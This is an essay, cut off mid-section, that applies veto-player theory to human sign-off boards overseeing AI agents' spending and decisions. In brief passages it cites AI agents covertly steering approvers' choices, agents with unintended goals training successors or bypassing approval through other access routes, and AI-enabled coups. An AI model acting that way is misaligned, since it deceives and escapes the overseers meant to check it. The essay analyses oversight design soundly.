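# How many independent approvers does a human sign-off board for AI really have?

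## What is a veto player, and what is a second human approver of AI actions for?

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change the status quo. The term comes from political science, where George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, used it to compare governments that have little else in common. A new law needs a majority in one parliament in Greece, while in the United States it needs the House of Representatives, the Senate and the President, unless two thirds of both chambers override the President. Tsebelis argues that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart.

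Organisations that use AI agents now face a version of the same question. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that can act as well as answer questions, for example by editing a database, sending an email or paying a supplier. A common safeguard is to have a person approve the riskier actions, and for some decisions an organisation may want several people to agree. Five approvers may be hardly safer than one if they all want the same thing. Political scientists were working on that problem for governments long before it arose for software.

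### When an approver has a veto

An approver is any person or body whose consent an organisation asks for before an action goes ahead. The status quo is whatever stays in force if no change is approved. The nominal number of approvers is the number on paper, so a form with three signature lines has a nominal number of three.

Some of the people on a sign-off form are really advisers. You can tell by asking what would happen if they refused. Suppose a firm's lawyer reads every large contract. The lawyer is an adviser if the sales director can sign a contract despite the lawyer's objection, and a veto player if the contract cannot take effect without the lawyer's signature.

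The number of veto players also depends on the voting rule. On a committee of five that decides by majority, no single member has a veto, because the other four can pass a proposal alone. Tsebelis treats such a committee as one collective veto player. Under a rule of unanimity, the same five people are five veto players. His example is the European Union, where governments had for years decided by unanimity in practice, so each held a veto. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting (a threshold above half but short of everyone). Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The governments had also just committed themselves to that market, so the voting rule was probably only part of the reason.

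A veto can cover one route and leave another open. When the French President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in parliament, the government tried to pass measures as ordinances, which need the President's signature, and he refused to sign. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. An approval step for an AI agent's payments has the same weakness if the agent can reach the payment system some other way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) discusses systems whose technical access exceeds their authorisation. Written restrictions on such systems work only when procedures and technical controls enforce them.

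Some approvers have the formal power to refuse but never use it. British bills need the monarch's assent, and no monarch has withheld it since Queen Anne did in 1708. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* lists adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to stop the action among the things a reviewer needs. An employee who approves an agent's request at five on a Friday, with a colleague waiting and no way to see the underlying documents, has roughly the same kind of nominal veto as the monarch.

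A veto protects whatever is already in place, good or bad. Tsebelis calls this a tautology and remarks on how often people ignore it. If five people must all agree before an AI agent can start, each of them can hold it back, but if the agent is already running and all five must agree to shut it down, any one of them can keep it running.

### Why some decisions stay with people

According to the principle on human oversight in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, so people should decide at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The requirements can then be loosened for agents that prove reliable. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the most-used internal platform at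 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

A spending limit is a convenient way to decide which of an AI agent's actions need a person's approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. It describes an arrangement in which an agent works alone and asks for a person's consent only when something has failed or the next step is critical, such as wiping a database or making a payment above a preset sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide for people who build agents, gives a formal version of this rule. The agent hands over to a person if its chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible,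 or the cost exceeds its "autonomous spending limit". Any one of these is enough, so a large purchase goes to a person even when the agent is confident and the firm could return the goods. Whoever can change the spending limit therefore controls how often the agent has to ask for approval.

The stakes are higher where agents do research on AI itself. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety research organisation Apollo Research describe AI companies handing agents first the work, then the checking, and eventually the decisions. Once it had the power to decide, an agent with goals its developers did not intend could train a successor that shares those goals, or release a model that proper tests would have stopped. The researchers propose that companies disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, such as those on large training runs and internal deployments, and report any case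 in which an agent made such a decision anyway. A small number of people, namely chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees, still make the most consequential of these decisions.

Leaving such authority with a few people is also a worry. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle for whoever controlled the systems. This is a forecast, since nobody has yet seized a state this way, and a purchasing agent's spending limit is a very long way from a coup. Still, the argument exposes a gap in the case for human sign-off. A rule that reserves a decision for humans doesn't settle which humans get to make it. If the rule names one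 person, the decision depends entirely on that person, and the obvious remedy is to add a second approver.

### Two jobs for a second approver

Suppose a purchasing director approves what an AI agent proposes to buy. The agent prepares a payment of $18,000 against an invoice for $1,800, and the director, in a hurry, approves it. A second approver who reads the invoice will stop the payment, even if that person wants exactly what the director wants, which is to pay suppliers the right amount. This protection is the error check, in which the second approver notices what the first one missed.

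On another day, the agent proposes, on the director's instructions, to move a contract to a more expensive firm that the director's brother owns. Every figure is correct and the director understands the deal, so a search for mistakes finds nothing. A second approver, who has no stake in the brother's firm and prefers the cheaper supplier, stops the deal. This protection, which comes from the second approver wanting something different from the first, is called the interest check.

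The director's loyal deputy might catch the extra zero but still sign the brother's contract, while a stranger with no loyalty to the director and no time to open invoices might refuse the contract but miss the zero.

Much current rule-making on human oversight of AI aims to catch errors. California's SB 947, for example, covers automated systems that help employers discipline or dismiss workers. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, an employer who relied primarily on such a system's output would have to direct a human reviewer to investigate independently and gather supporting material, such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. The employer could not use the output if the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer could not corroborate it. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according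 to Sen. McNerney's office, and it went to the governor. These provisions guard against wrong outputs but do less to stop a manager with a grudge from using an accurate one, because the reviewer takes direction from the employer.

Even the error check is fragile when the approver relies on the AI's judgment. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily, and recommends monitoring how often human approvers override the agent and how long they take to respond. A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own, since it could mean that the agent is good or that the approver is inattentive. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. They do not report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so it is unclear how much of the 86% is due to persuasion.

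They suggest a more direct test, which is to slip deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and record the share that the approvers override. US airport security does something similar when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Such tests probably overstate how well approvers perform, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Even an approver who caught every planted flaw could still supply no interest check, because none of the approvers wants those flaws to get through, whereas one of them does want the contract for the director's brother.

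A second approver helps most when they miss different errors from the first. If each misses one error in ten and their misses are independent, one error in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same errors, perhaps because both read the same AI-written summary, one in ten still gets through.

Veto players theory covers only the interest check. Tsebelis assumes that each player knows what it wants and can compare any proposal with the status quo, so the theory does not cover players misreading a proposal. It does allow for redundant veto players, whose preferred outcome lies among those of the others (he calls this absorption). Such a player adds no further interest check, but may still be very good at catching errors.

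### A board of five

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent commit the firm's money, but the agent must ask a person before committing more than $20,000. A five-person board can change that limit only if all five members agree. The board and its figures are hypothetical, and the arithmetic about them does not come from a published study.

The status quo is a limit of $20,000. Four of the members are employees or appointees of the firm, and their ideal limits are $60,000, $62,000, $65,000 and $70,000. The fifth member, an outsider, would like $30,000. All five want a higher limit, but they disagree about how much higher.

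If each member prefers whichever limit is closer to their own ideal, as Tsebelis assumes political parties do, and votes accordingly, a proposal to raise the limit to 50 wins four votes. Even the member who wants 70 would rather have 50, which is 20 away from that ideal, than the present 20, which is 50 away. The outsider, who wants 30, refuses because 50 is 20 away and the present limit is only 10 away. The limit stays at 20. If the board decided by majority, the proposal would pass four to one, and the outsider would in effect be an adviser.

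The outsider's refusal was an interest check, because all five understood the proposal and one of them disliked it. If a typo had changed the proposed limit from 30 to 300, any careful reader on the board could have caught it, whatever limit that person wanted.

The vetoes can also block a lower limit. If the agent wastes a lot of money and the outsider then wants to lower the limit from 20 to 5, any one of the four insiders can keep it at 20.

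One number per person is enough to pose the problem, although real approvers seldom have a figure in mind to the nearest thousand, and they haggle, trade favours and change their minds. On paper this board has five approvers, and its rules give each of them a veto. Suppose the member who wants 62 resigns and the firm leaves the seat empty, so that four people must agree to any change. Could the firm then do anything it could not do before? If not, how many approvers did it have to begin with?

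## When does one approver's consent make another's redundant?

If the member who wants a limit of $62,000 leaves the board, the firm gains no new options. That member would have accepted any change the other four would accept, whatever the limit is at the time. Tsebelis worked out the general rule.

In his model each veto player has an ideal point, the outcome that player would choose alone, and prefers whichever outcome is nearer to it. If the present limit is $20,000, a board member who wants $60,000 will accept anything between $20,000 and $100,000, because every limit in that range is less than $40,000 from the ideal. The political scientist Steffen Ganghof's critical review of this literature, *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003), gives the general formula, in which a player with ideal point *x* accepts everything between the status quo *s* and 2*x* − *s*.

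The formula gives upper ends of 104, 110 and 120 for the other three insiders, so all four agree on anything between 20 and 100. The insider who wants the smallest increase sets the upper end. This range is the winset, the set of changes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Tsebelis uses its size to measure how easily a political system can change. When the winset is small, only small changes are possible, and the players may not bother with them if changing a law takes effort.

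If the firm adds a fifth insider, who wants 63 and accepts anything up to 106, the winset is still 20 to 100. If the firm instead adds the outsider, who wants 30 and accepts nothing above 40, the winset shrinks to between 20 and 40.

The two newcomers differ in whether their ideal points fall inside the Pareto set of the four insiders. The Pareto set contains the outcomes that nobody can change without making some veto player worse off. For the insiders it runs from 60 to 70. At a limit of 65, an increase would make the member who wants 60 worse off, and a cut would do the same to the member who wants 70. At a limit of 50, all four would gain from a move to 60, so 50 is outside the set. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, adding a veto player whose ideal point lies in the Pareto set of the existing ones leaves the winset unchanged.

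### Why a member in between never refuses alone

In the proposal to raise the limit from 20 to 50, the halfway point is 35. Everyone whose ideal limit is above 35 is nearer to 50 than to 20 and favours the change, and everyone below 35 opposes it. If the members who want 60 and 65 both favour it, so does anyone between them. The same is true of any other proposal, because its supporters are all on one side of its halfway point.

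The argument also works when a proposal covers several issues at once, such as the spending limit and the number of payments the agent may make in a day. Each ideal point is then a point on a plane, or in a space with more dimensions, and the halfway point becomes a straight line or a flat surface that divides the space in two. Write *x* for a player's ideal point, *s* for the status quo and *p* for the proposal. The player favours the proposal if |*x* − *p*|² < |*x* − *s*|². Multiply this out, and |*x*|² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

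2*x* · (*p* − *s*) > |*p*|² − |*s*|².

For a given proposal, only *x* varies in the inequality, so the ideal points that satisfy it fill a half-space, the region on one side of the dividing surface. If several ideal points satisfy the inequality, so does any weighted average of them. In this model, the weighted averages of a group's ideal points make up its Pareto set. On a plane, this set is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the ideal points.

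Tsebelis proves the rule by contradiction, using an argument he credits to Macartan Humphreys. If a player refuses a change that all the others want, a surface halfway between the old and new outcomes separates that player's ideal point from all of theirs. The objector's ideal point therefore cannot lie among theirs, as the rule requires.

An approver whose position lies between those of two others is redundant, and the more intuitive case of approvers who want the same thing is a special case of this rule. By his own account, Tsebelis's 1995 version absorbed only players with identical preferences, so a player located between two others still counted in full. Under the later rule, a socialist party that joins a coalition of social democrats and communists, and stands between them, makes no difference to which laws can pass. On the board, a new member who wanted 50 would share an ideal point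 with nobody and belong to no bloc, and the firm might well regard them as its most independent approver. But any change that suits both the outsider at 30 and the insider at 70 also suits someone at 50, so the new member's veto would never stop anything the other two would let through.

### How far apart the approvers are

When the only issue is a single number, every ideal point lies between the lowest and the highest, so the rule never leaves more than two players. Among the four insiders, the two who count are the members who want 60 and 70. When the outsider, who wants 30, joins, the member at 60 becomes redundant, although that member's veto used to set the top of the winset. The number of players who count stays at two, while the Pareto set grows from 60–70 to 30–70.

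| Who must agree | Number of approvers | Pareto set | Changes all would accept from a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four insiders | 4 | 60 to 70 | 20 to 100 |
| Four insiders and a member who wants 63 | 5 | 60 to 70 | 20 to 100 |
| Four insiders and the outsider | 5 | 30 to 70 | 20 to 40 |
| The outsider and the insider who wants 70 | 2 | 30 to 70 | 20 to 40 |

Two well-chosen people give this firm as much of an interest check as the whole board of five, and more than any number of extra insiders with ideals between 60 and 70 could. Tsebelis (1995) stated the two relevant propositions in *Decision Making in Political Systems*. Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because the smaller group also accepts everything the larger group accepts. Moving two veto players further apart along the same line never enlarges it either. In both cases the winset may stay the same, and it often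 does when a player is added. In the introduction to *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) warns that simply counting veto players may mislead, since the others may absorb a large proportion of them.

How much the outsider protects the firm depends on where the limit starts. If it started at 50, the four insiders alone could raise it to anything up to 70, but with the outsider on the board they couldn't move it at all. If it started at 90, everyone would want a cut. The limit could fall as far as 50, because the keenest insider, who wants 70, would refuse anything lower, and the outsider's veto wouldn't change that range. So a cautious outsider can check increases but can't bring a reckless limit down further than the keenest insider will allow.

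The idea that a second veto is worth having only if its holder wants something different is much older than the geometry. Montesquieu, in a passage that Tsebelis quotes, argued that people distinguished by birth or wealth needed their own legislative chamber because most decisions in a common assembly would go against them. James Madison, defending a separate US Senate, wrote that the improbability of "sinister combinations" would be "in proportion to the dissimilarity of the two bodies". This is close to the second proposition. Madison gave no rule for a body whose preferences lie between those of two others, and such a rule seems hard to derive without the geometry.

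### Counting the veto players in a government

To count the veto players in a real political system, Tsebelis starts with the institutions whose consent the constitution requires, such as a president or a chamber of parliament. If a stable group of parties controls one of these institutions, he replaces the institution with those parties. Finally, he removes every player that the others absorb.

Counting an institution's parties instead of the institution itself can raise the number of veto players. If a parliament has five parties with a fifth of the seats each, and any three may combine to pass a law, the whole parliament is one veto player, like any committee that decides by majority. But if three of the parties form a lasting government and pass laws only with each other, each of the three can block a law. There are then three veto players, and fewer changes can pass than when majorities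 were free to shift. A president with a veto would be a fourth, unless the president's preferences lay among those of the three parties.

This explains why the French President's signature matters in some years and is a formality in others. When the President comes from the same majority as the government, the governing parties absorb the presidential veto, and it makes no political difference whether a measure is an ordinance or a law. The veto mattered under Mitterrand because he came from the opposing side. Tsebelis likewise counts two or three veto players in Germany, depending on whether the parties that govern in the lower house also control the upper house.

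Tsebelis argues that if American parties were homogeneous and disciplined, a party holding the House, the Senate and the presidency would amount to a single veto player, and a party holding two of the three would leave two veto players. But members of Congress do not vote as a bloc, so he treats the country as having three veto players whose distance from one another varies over time. He describes the three as close together but not identical in 1993 and 1994, when one party held all three institutions. President Clinton's ambitious health care plan still failed. Tsebelis attributes this to existing policy lying between what the President, the House and the Senate wanted, so that only small changes could get through. His explanation leaves out the filibuster, which lets a large minority of senators block a bill, so the plan's failure is weak evidence for his account of the distances.

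The American caveat also applies to a company's board. The four insiders can't be counted as one approver just because one firm employs or appointed them all. With the limit at 20, the member who wants 70 would accept a limit of 110, but the member who wants 60 would refuse it. A shared employer is a reason to suspect that approvers want similar things, but applying the rule requires knowing what each of them wants. Boards that can decide without unanimity need a different calculation.

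### The same goal and different votes

On a national scale, approvers' preferences can seldom be looked up as a single number. Ganghof's main objection is that the theory doesn't separate preferences about outcomes, such as a growing economy or a fair tax system, from preferences about policies, such as a particular tax rate. People's policy preferences also depend on their beliefs about which policy will bring about which outcome and on the constraints they work under, so two people who want the same outcome can vote for different policies.

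Ganghof's example is German taxation. Political parties choose the judges of the Constitutional Court, and Tsebelis concludes that courts chosen this way will usually be redundant as veto players, because the parties pick judges whose positions they know. Ganghof replies that parties may often have to choose judges for their general aims, since nobody knows how a judge will rule on a particular tax. German parties and judges both accepted the principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the parties also had to consider the budget, the next election and economic efficiency, so they nearly always ended up favouring unequal treatment. The judges had to reach a ruling they could defend in law, and could well arrive at equal treatment. Ganghof finds that the Court became a crucial veto player on tax questions, although its members shared the principles of the parties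 that chose them.

An organisation that wants a second approver could take some encouragement from this. A company lawyer and a sales director may both want the firm to prosper and never be sued. But if the lawyer has to sign a statement that a contract is lawful, and the sales director has to meet a quarterly target, they will still disagree about contracts. Whether their duties differ enough to matter is an empirical question that one German court can't settle.

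Approvers can also come to agree because their beliefs change. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand under Labour governments that did not in principle favour lower taxes for the rich. Tsebelis attributes the size of their cuts to single-party government. Ganghof thinks this leaves out why left-wing parties wanted the cuts at all. He argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would do to their economies. If one event can change ministers' minds in several countries, one event may also change the minds of a board. If an agent lost a large sum in its first week, five members might end up with the same ideal limit, whatever they wanted before.

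The model also assumes that every player gives the same weight to every issue. Suppose two board members both want a limit of 60 and ten payments a day, the agent now has a limit of 20 and ten payments a day, and someone proposes a limit of 60 and forty payments a day. If one more payment matters exactly as much as another thousand dollars, both members accept, since the proposal is 30 away from their ideal and the status quo is 40 away. If one of them cares ten times as much about the number of payments, that member refuses, even though both have the same ideal point. The algebra depends on this assumption too, because the |*x*|² terms cancel only if everybody measures distance in the same way. Ganghof remarks that without the assumption virtually nothing general could be said about veto players, though he is thinking of the opposite case, in which players agree easily because they care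 about different issues.

Even if everyone weighs the issues alike, an approver may be redundant on one and essential on another. Tsebelis observes that social democrats and Christian democrats, as veto players in a coalition, would agree on pension reform but not on whether education should be religious or secular. The board member who wants a limit of 62 might be the only one who wants the agent to make forty payments a day, while everyone else wants ten. That member's veto never matters in a vote on the spending limit but decides a vote to cut the daily number from forty to ten. Any count of a board's independent approvers therefore applies to a particular kind of decision, and approvers who look redundant on small purchases may not be redundant on hiring.

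### What an approver will settle for

Even on a single issue, an ideal point does not fully describe an approver's preferences. The model treats a limit that is 10 too high and one that is 10 too low as equally bad. Most people who approve payments would find this strange, because nobody blames them for a purchase that did not happen. Suppose the new insider who wants 63 regards each thousand dollars above that figure as twice as bad as a thousand below it. For this member, the present limit of 20 is 43 too low, which is as bad as being 21.5 too high. The member therefore refuses anything above 84.5, and the winset of the five insiders ends there instead of at 100. An approver whose ideal point lies within the range of the others' can thus still add a check by being more averse than they are to a limit that is too high.

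Ganghof questions a related assumption, that a player accepts any improvement, however small. He proposes a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point at which a player will accept a new policy, divided by the distance of the status quo from that point. In Tsebelis's theory the ratio is always one. An opposition party may have a lower ratio, because voters tend to reward the government for getting things done, and the opposition will want a substantial policy gain to make up for that. A small party that enjoys being in government may have a ratio above one and accept policies it likes somewhat less than the existing ones.

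On the board, the outsider's ideal is 10 away from the present limit, so at a ratio of 0.6 the outsider would accept only limits within 6 of that ideal, from 24 to 36. The insider who wants 63 is 43 away from the present limit and, at the same ratio, would accept nothing below 37.2. If both behave this way, they cannot agree on any change, although both want a limit higher than 20. The insider at 63 is redundant by the absorption rule, but here that insider helps cause the deadlock. At a ratio of 1.5, the outsider would accept limits up to 45, including some further from the ideal than the present one.

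The ratio is hard to use in practice because an organisation chart doesn't show it. Ganghof's example of the Australian Senate shows how easily a guess can go wrong. Other scholars had classed strong upper houses under opposition control as competitive veto players, which obstruct. But for most of the period since 1962, small parties and independents have held the balance of power in the Senate. They had virtually no chance of governing, so they gained little by hurting the government and took care to avoid accusations of obstruction. Veto players with no prospect of governing may therefore be easier to satisfy than those competing for office.

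Tsebelis also leaves out side payments, in which a player agrees to something unwelcome in return for a favour elsewhere. He excludes them because they would make almost any outcome acceptable to everyone and end systematic analysis, though he does not claim that they are impossible. That is a fair reason for a theorist, but it doesn't help a firm whose approvers might make such deals. A review of his book published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, criticises the whole framework as a narrow application of established work on property rights and exchange. On that view, a veto has value, and its holder can trade it for favours.

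The insiders on this board would be strongly tempted to trade for the outsider's consent. Raising the limit from 20 to 50 would leave the outsider 10 further from their ideal and each of the four insiders 30 nearer to theirs. If these distances mattered equally to everyone, which is not an assumption of the model, the insiders would gain 120 in total and would need to give up only a little over 10 to win the outsider's consent. They might offer a budget for the outsider's favourite project or support in a later vote. The outsider can therefore be sure of holding the firm to the range of 20 to 40 only when nobody has anything to offer.

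### Who writes the proposal

The vetoes leave many possible outcomes in the winset, and which one the board adopts depends on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis calls this person the agenda setter. In his simplest case, one player makes an offer that the others can only accept or reject, so the agenda setter picks whatever he or she likes best among the outcomes the others will accept.

Suppose the chair of the board is the insider who wants 65. The chair will propose a limit just under 40, and the outsider will vote for it because it is very slightly better than 20. If the outsider makes the proposal instead, it will be 30, and the four insiders will vote for it. The limit therefore differs by nearly $10,000 depending on who proposes it, even though the five members and their vetoes are the same. Among insiders alone, the newcomer who wants 63 could propose 63 and get it, despite having no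 effect on the result as a voter. The absorption rule therefore helps a firm identify whose veto it could remove, but it is a poor guide to whose influence the firm could ignore.

The European Union changed which side made the last proposal, the Parliament or the governments, while both kept the power to refuse. In Tsebelis's account, which he admits is very simplified, the Parliament made the last proposal to the governments under a 1987 procedure. Under the procedure that the Maastricht Treaty introduced a few years later, the governments made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the Parliament. According to the theory, this should have moved laws closer to what the governments wanted. The complaint about having only a veto is far older. The earliest version Tsebelis found is in Livy's history of Rome, in a passage on the tribunes of the common people, who could only protest by veto while the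 other party held executive power.

The agenda setter, who writes the proposal, has more choice when the winset is larger. With four insiders on the board, the agenda setter can choose from a range $80,000 wide, and with the outsider present the range is $20,000. A distant approver thus limits the agenda setter as well as the other voters, which is probably the better reason to want one when the proposals come from an AI agent. If the agent drafts each request and people can only approve or reject it, the agent is the agenda setter. Tsebelis points out that the US Congress can rewrite a president's draft and send back a bill that the president must accept or veto whole, which is why he thinks Congress has more power over legislation. Approvers who can only approve or reject an agent's request are in the president's position, and letting them amend it and send it back with a lower figure would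 put them in the position of Congress.

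## How do approvers with separate titles come to share interests?

The four insiders on the five-person board want limits between $60,000 and $70,000. The absorption rule takes those figures as given, so it doesn't explain how four people with different jobs came to want almost the same limit. They may agree on the merits. Or one person may have picked all four, or be able to fire them, in which case it makes little sense to count their signatures separately.

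### Who appoints the approver

Whoever fills a seat can pick someone whose veto will be redundant, as Tsebelis expects parties to do with constitutional judges. The appointee doesn't need to share the appointer's views. Suppose the outsider resigns, and a chief executive who wants to raise the limit from 20 to 65 chooses the replacement. Anyone whose ideal limit is above the halfway point of 42.5 will vote for 65. The chief executive could therefore appoint someone who wants 45 and who sincerely complains at every meeting that 65 is too much. This newcomer would look independent, and would narrow the winset of the four insiders from 20–100 to 20–70, but wouldn't block 65.

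In companies the appointer's influence is less direct, since shareholders generally elect the directors at an annual meeting (Hasan and Miah, 2024, *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*). *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) uses a simple proxy for this influence, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which it calls "co-option". If seven of ten directors arrived after the chief executive, co-option is 0.7, even if all seven are formally independent. As co-option rises, the chief executive is less likely to lose the job for poor performance. The chief executive's pay also rises without a matching increase in its dependence on performance, and the company invests more. Coles and colleagues think co-option would have more explanatory power than the usual measure of board independence if the two were tested against each other.

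These results fit the idea that directors are loyal to whoever brought them in, but they are associations, and loyalty may not be the cause. The longer a chief executive stays, the more new directors join the board. Those who stay longest may be good at the job, and their boards may have sound reasons to keep them and pay them well.

*Do co-opted directors mitigate managerial myopia?* has a design better suited to showing cause and effect. It examines research and development spending, using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate governance, as an outside shock. No single company chose the law, so the board changes it forced are less likely to reflect how good a particular chief executive was. The paper finds that co-option leads to significantly higher research spending, supposedly because managers who worry less about dismissal invest for the longer term. The design works only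 if the law affected research solely through the make-up of boards, but Sarbanes-Oxley changed many other things, including accounting controls. It is also unclear whether the extra spending is beneficial, since managers would spend more on research if they could safely plan ten years ahead, but also if their boards had stopped objecting.

People who need an approval can also choose allies who already control the approver. In a parliamentary system, several combinations of parties could often form a government. If an upper house can block laws, parties have a reason to prefer a combination that also has a majority there, because the upper house then adds no veto player.

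Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, tested whether governing coalitions tend to be ones that also control the institutions able to veto their laws. They studied 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015, using a conditional logit model to compare each coalition that formed with the others that could have formed in the same parliament. Eight of the countries had an institution with an absolute or nearly absolute veto over ordinary laws. Seven were upper houses, and the eighth was a Finnish rule that let a third of the members of parliament suspend a law until after the next election. Ganghof and Eppner scored how restrictive each institution was by counting how many of six features it had that should make it more of an obstacle, such as a power to dismiss the cabinet. Coalitions that controlled a restrictive institution were more likely to form, other things being equal, but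 control of a permissive one made no such difference.

Comparing coalitions within the same parliament is a strength because it keeps general differences between countries such as Italy and Sweden from driving the result. The contrast between restrictive and permissive institutions is weaker. Six institutions scored four points, and the only two permissive ones, with two points each, were the upper houses of Germany and Australia. Ganghof and Eppner name both countries at the outset as places where the upper house seems to have no effect on who governs, so their index may partly restate the puzzle. Earlier studies disagreed about whether vetoes affect the choice of coalition at all.

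### Who can dismiss the approver

The power to dismiss an approver can neutralise that approver's veto even if no one uses the power. The outsider, who wants a limit of 30, would normally refuse the proposal to raise it from 20 to 50. But suppose the chief executive can remove the outsider and leave the seat empty, and everyone expects the other four to then set the limit at 65. The outsider can no longer keep the limit at 20 and must choose between 50 and 65. Since 50 is closer to 30, the outsider votes for 50, and the minutes record that five people approved the increase. Even an outsider who doesn't care about keeping the seat would vote this way.

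The US Congress tried to prevent this when it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had two Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, the former chair, resigned as is customary, which left two commissioners from each party. In March Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of the statutory grounds and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

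Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld such protection. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that commissioners exercise the president's power and must therefore answer to him. He also drew on Alexander Hamilton's argument that putting several people in charge tends to hide faults, because nobody knows whom to blame. That is a fair objection to any board on which five people must agree, since each can blame the other four if the AI agent wastes the money.

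According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this applies to bodies such as the Tax Court. It ruled separately on the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, in *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling, in which the administration lost because it had not let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case. The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

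The decision matters most for bodies whose independence rests on mixed membership. The nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*, written before the ruling, counts 33 full-time federal boards and commissions. Of these, 23 have a party-balance rule, typically a cap limiting any one party to a bare majority of the seats. A cap stops a president from filling every seat with allies, but it doesn't require the president to fill the remaining seats. By the Partnership's count, nine of these bodies had no member from the opposition party.

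The effect of an empty seat depends on the board's other rules. The Consumer Product Safety Commission shrank from five members to one, who holds its full authority and has continued to issue safety standards and settle with companies. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, needs a minimum number of members to decide anything, so after the dismissals it could not rule on a case for several months. A few days after the Supreme Court's decision, Trump removed the last three members of the four-seat Election Assistance Commission, one of them a Republican whom he allowed to resign. FedManager's *President Trump Ousts Election Assistance Commission Members as Democrats Blast Move* reports that the commission can take no official action until new members arrive. The White House defended the removals by claiming a right to dismiss people who "may not be totally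 aligned" with the task of securing elections, according to WHYY's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission*. A firm drafting rules for a sign-off board faces the same choice. Dismissing an outsider removes the outsider's veto if the rule requires the consent of all current members, but prevents any change to the limit if the rule requires five signatures.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by requiring supermajorities, so that a commission could not act without a vote from the minority party. The Federal Election Commission has worked that way for years. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, and it cannot take enforcement action without votes from both parties. But as Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter* points out, a president who can dismiss commissioners at will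 can dismiss any who vote against the interests of the president's party. Trump had already removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had held her seat for 23 years.

For a long time, presidents filled the opposition's seats on that commission from a list drawn up by the opposition's leaders in Congress. This was only a custom, but it probably did more for independence than the rule about party labels, because it let the other side choose its own representative. Without it, the law still guarantees a Democrat's vote, but a Republican president can look for an agreeable Democrat. The rules on party balance may not last either. A commentator on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects legal challenges to them and to quorum requirements.

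Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome in *Slaughter* but worried about the combined effect of several agencies now answering to the same person, when each can make rules, investigate and judge disputes. He imagines a business out of favour with the White House that survives an investigation by one agency, then faces a new rule from a second and a prosecution by a third. In the past, the officials in charge of each agency might have disagreed about whether the business deserved this treatment.

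The dismissals clearly changed who sits on these boards. It is much harder to establish how many of the remaining members now vote differently to keep their seats, because a vote cast out of fear looks the same as any other.

An inconvenient approver can be replaced, or the office itself can lose its veto. Three of the eight institutions in Ganghof and Eppner's study lost their strong vetoes, in Sweden in 1970, Finland in the late 1980s and Belgium in 1995. All three were among the six restrictive ones. That alone is weak evidence, because three institutions picked at random from the eight would all be restrictive about 36% of the time. But Ganghof and Eppner also account for which parties controlled each institution over the years, and find that restrictive vetoes are more likely to disappear unless the same parties consistently control both the vetoing body and the lower house. They also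 mention the Canadian Senate, which many people believe has kept its absolute veto by rarely using it. If that is right, some of the longest-lasting approvers have lasted because they seldom refuse.

### Careers that rise and fall together

Pay and promotion influence approvers in the same way as the threat of dismissal, but less strongly. An approver whose bonus depends on this year's sales will be inclined to favor the sales director's proposals, and so will one who hopes to work for the sales director next year. Keeping the two careers separate can backfire as a remedy, as Buisseret (2013) shows with a mathematical model in *A Political Economy of the Separation of Electoral Origin*.

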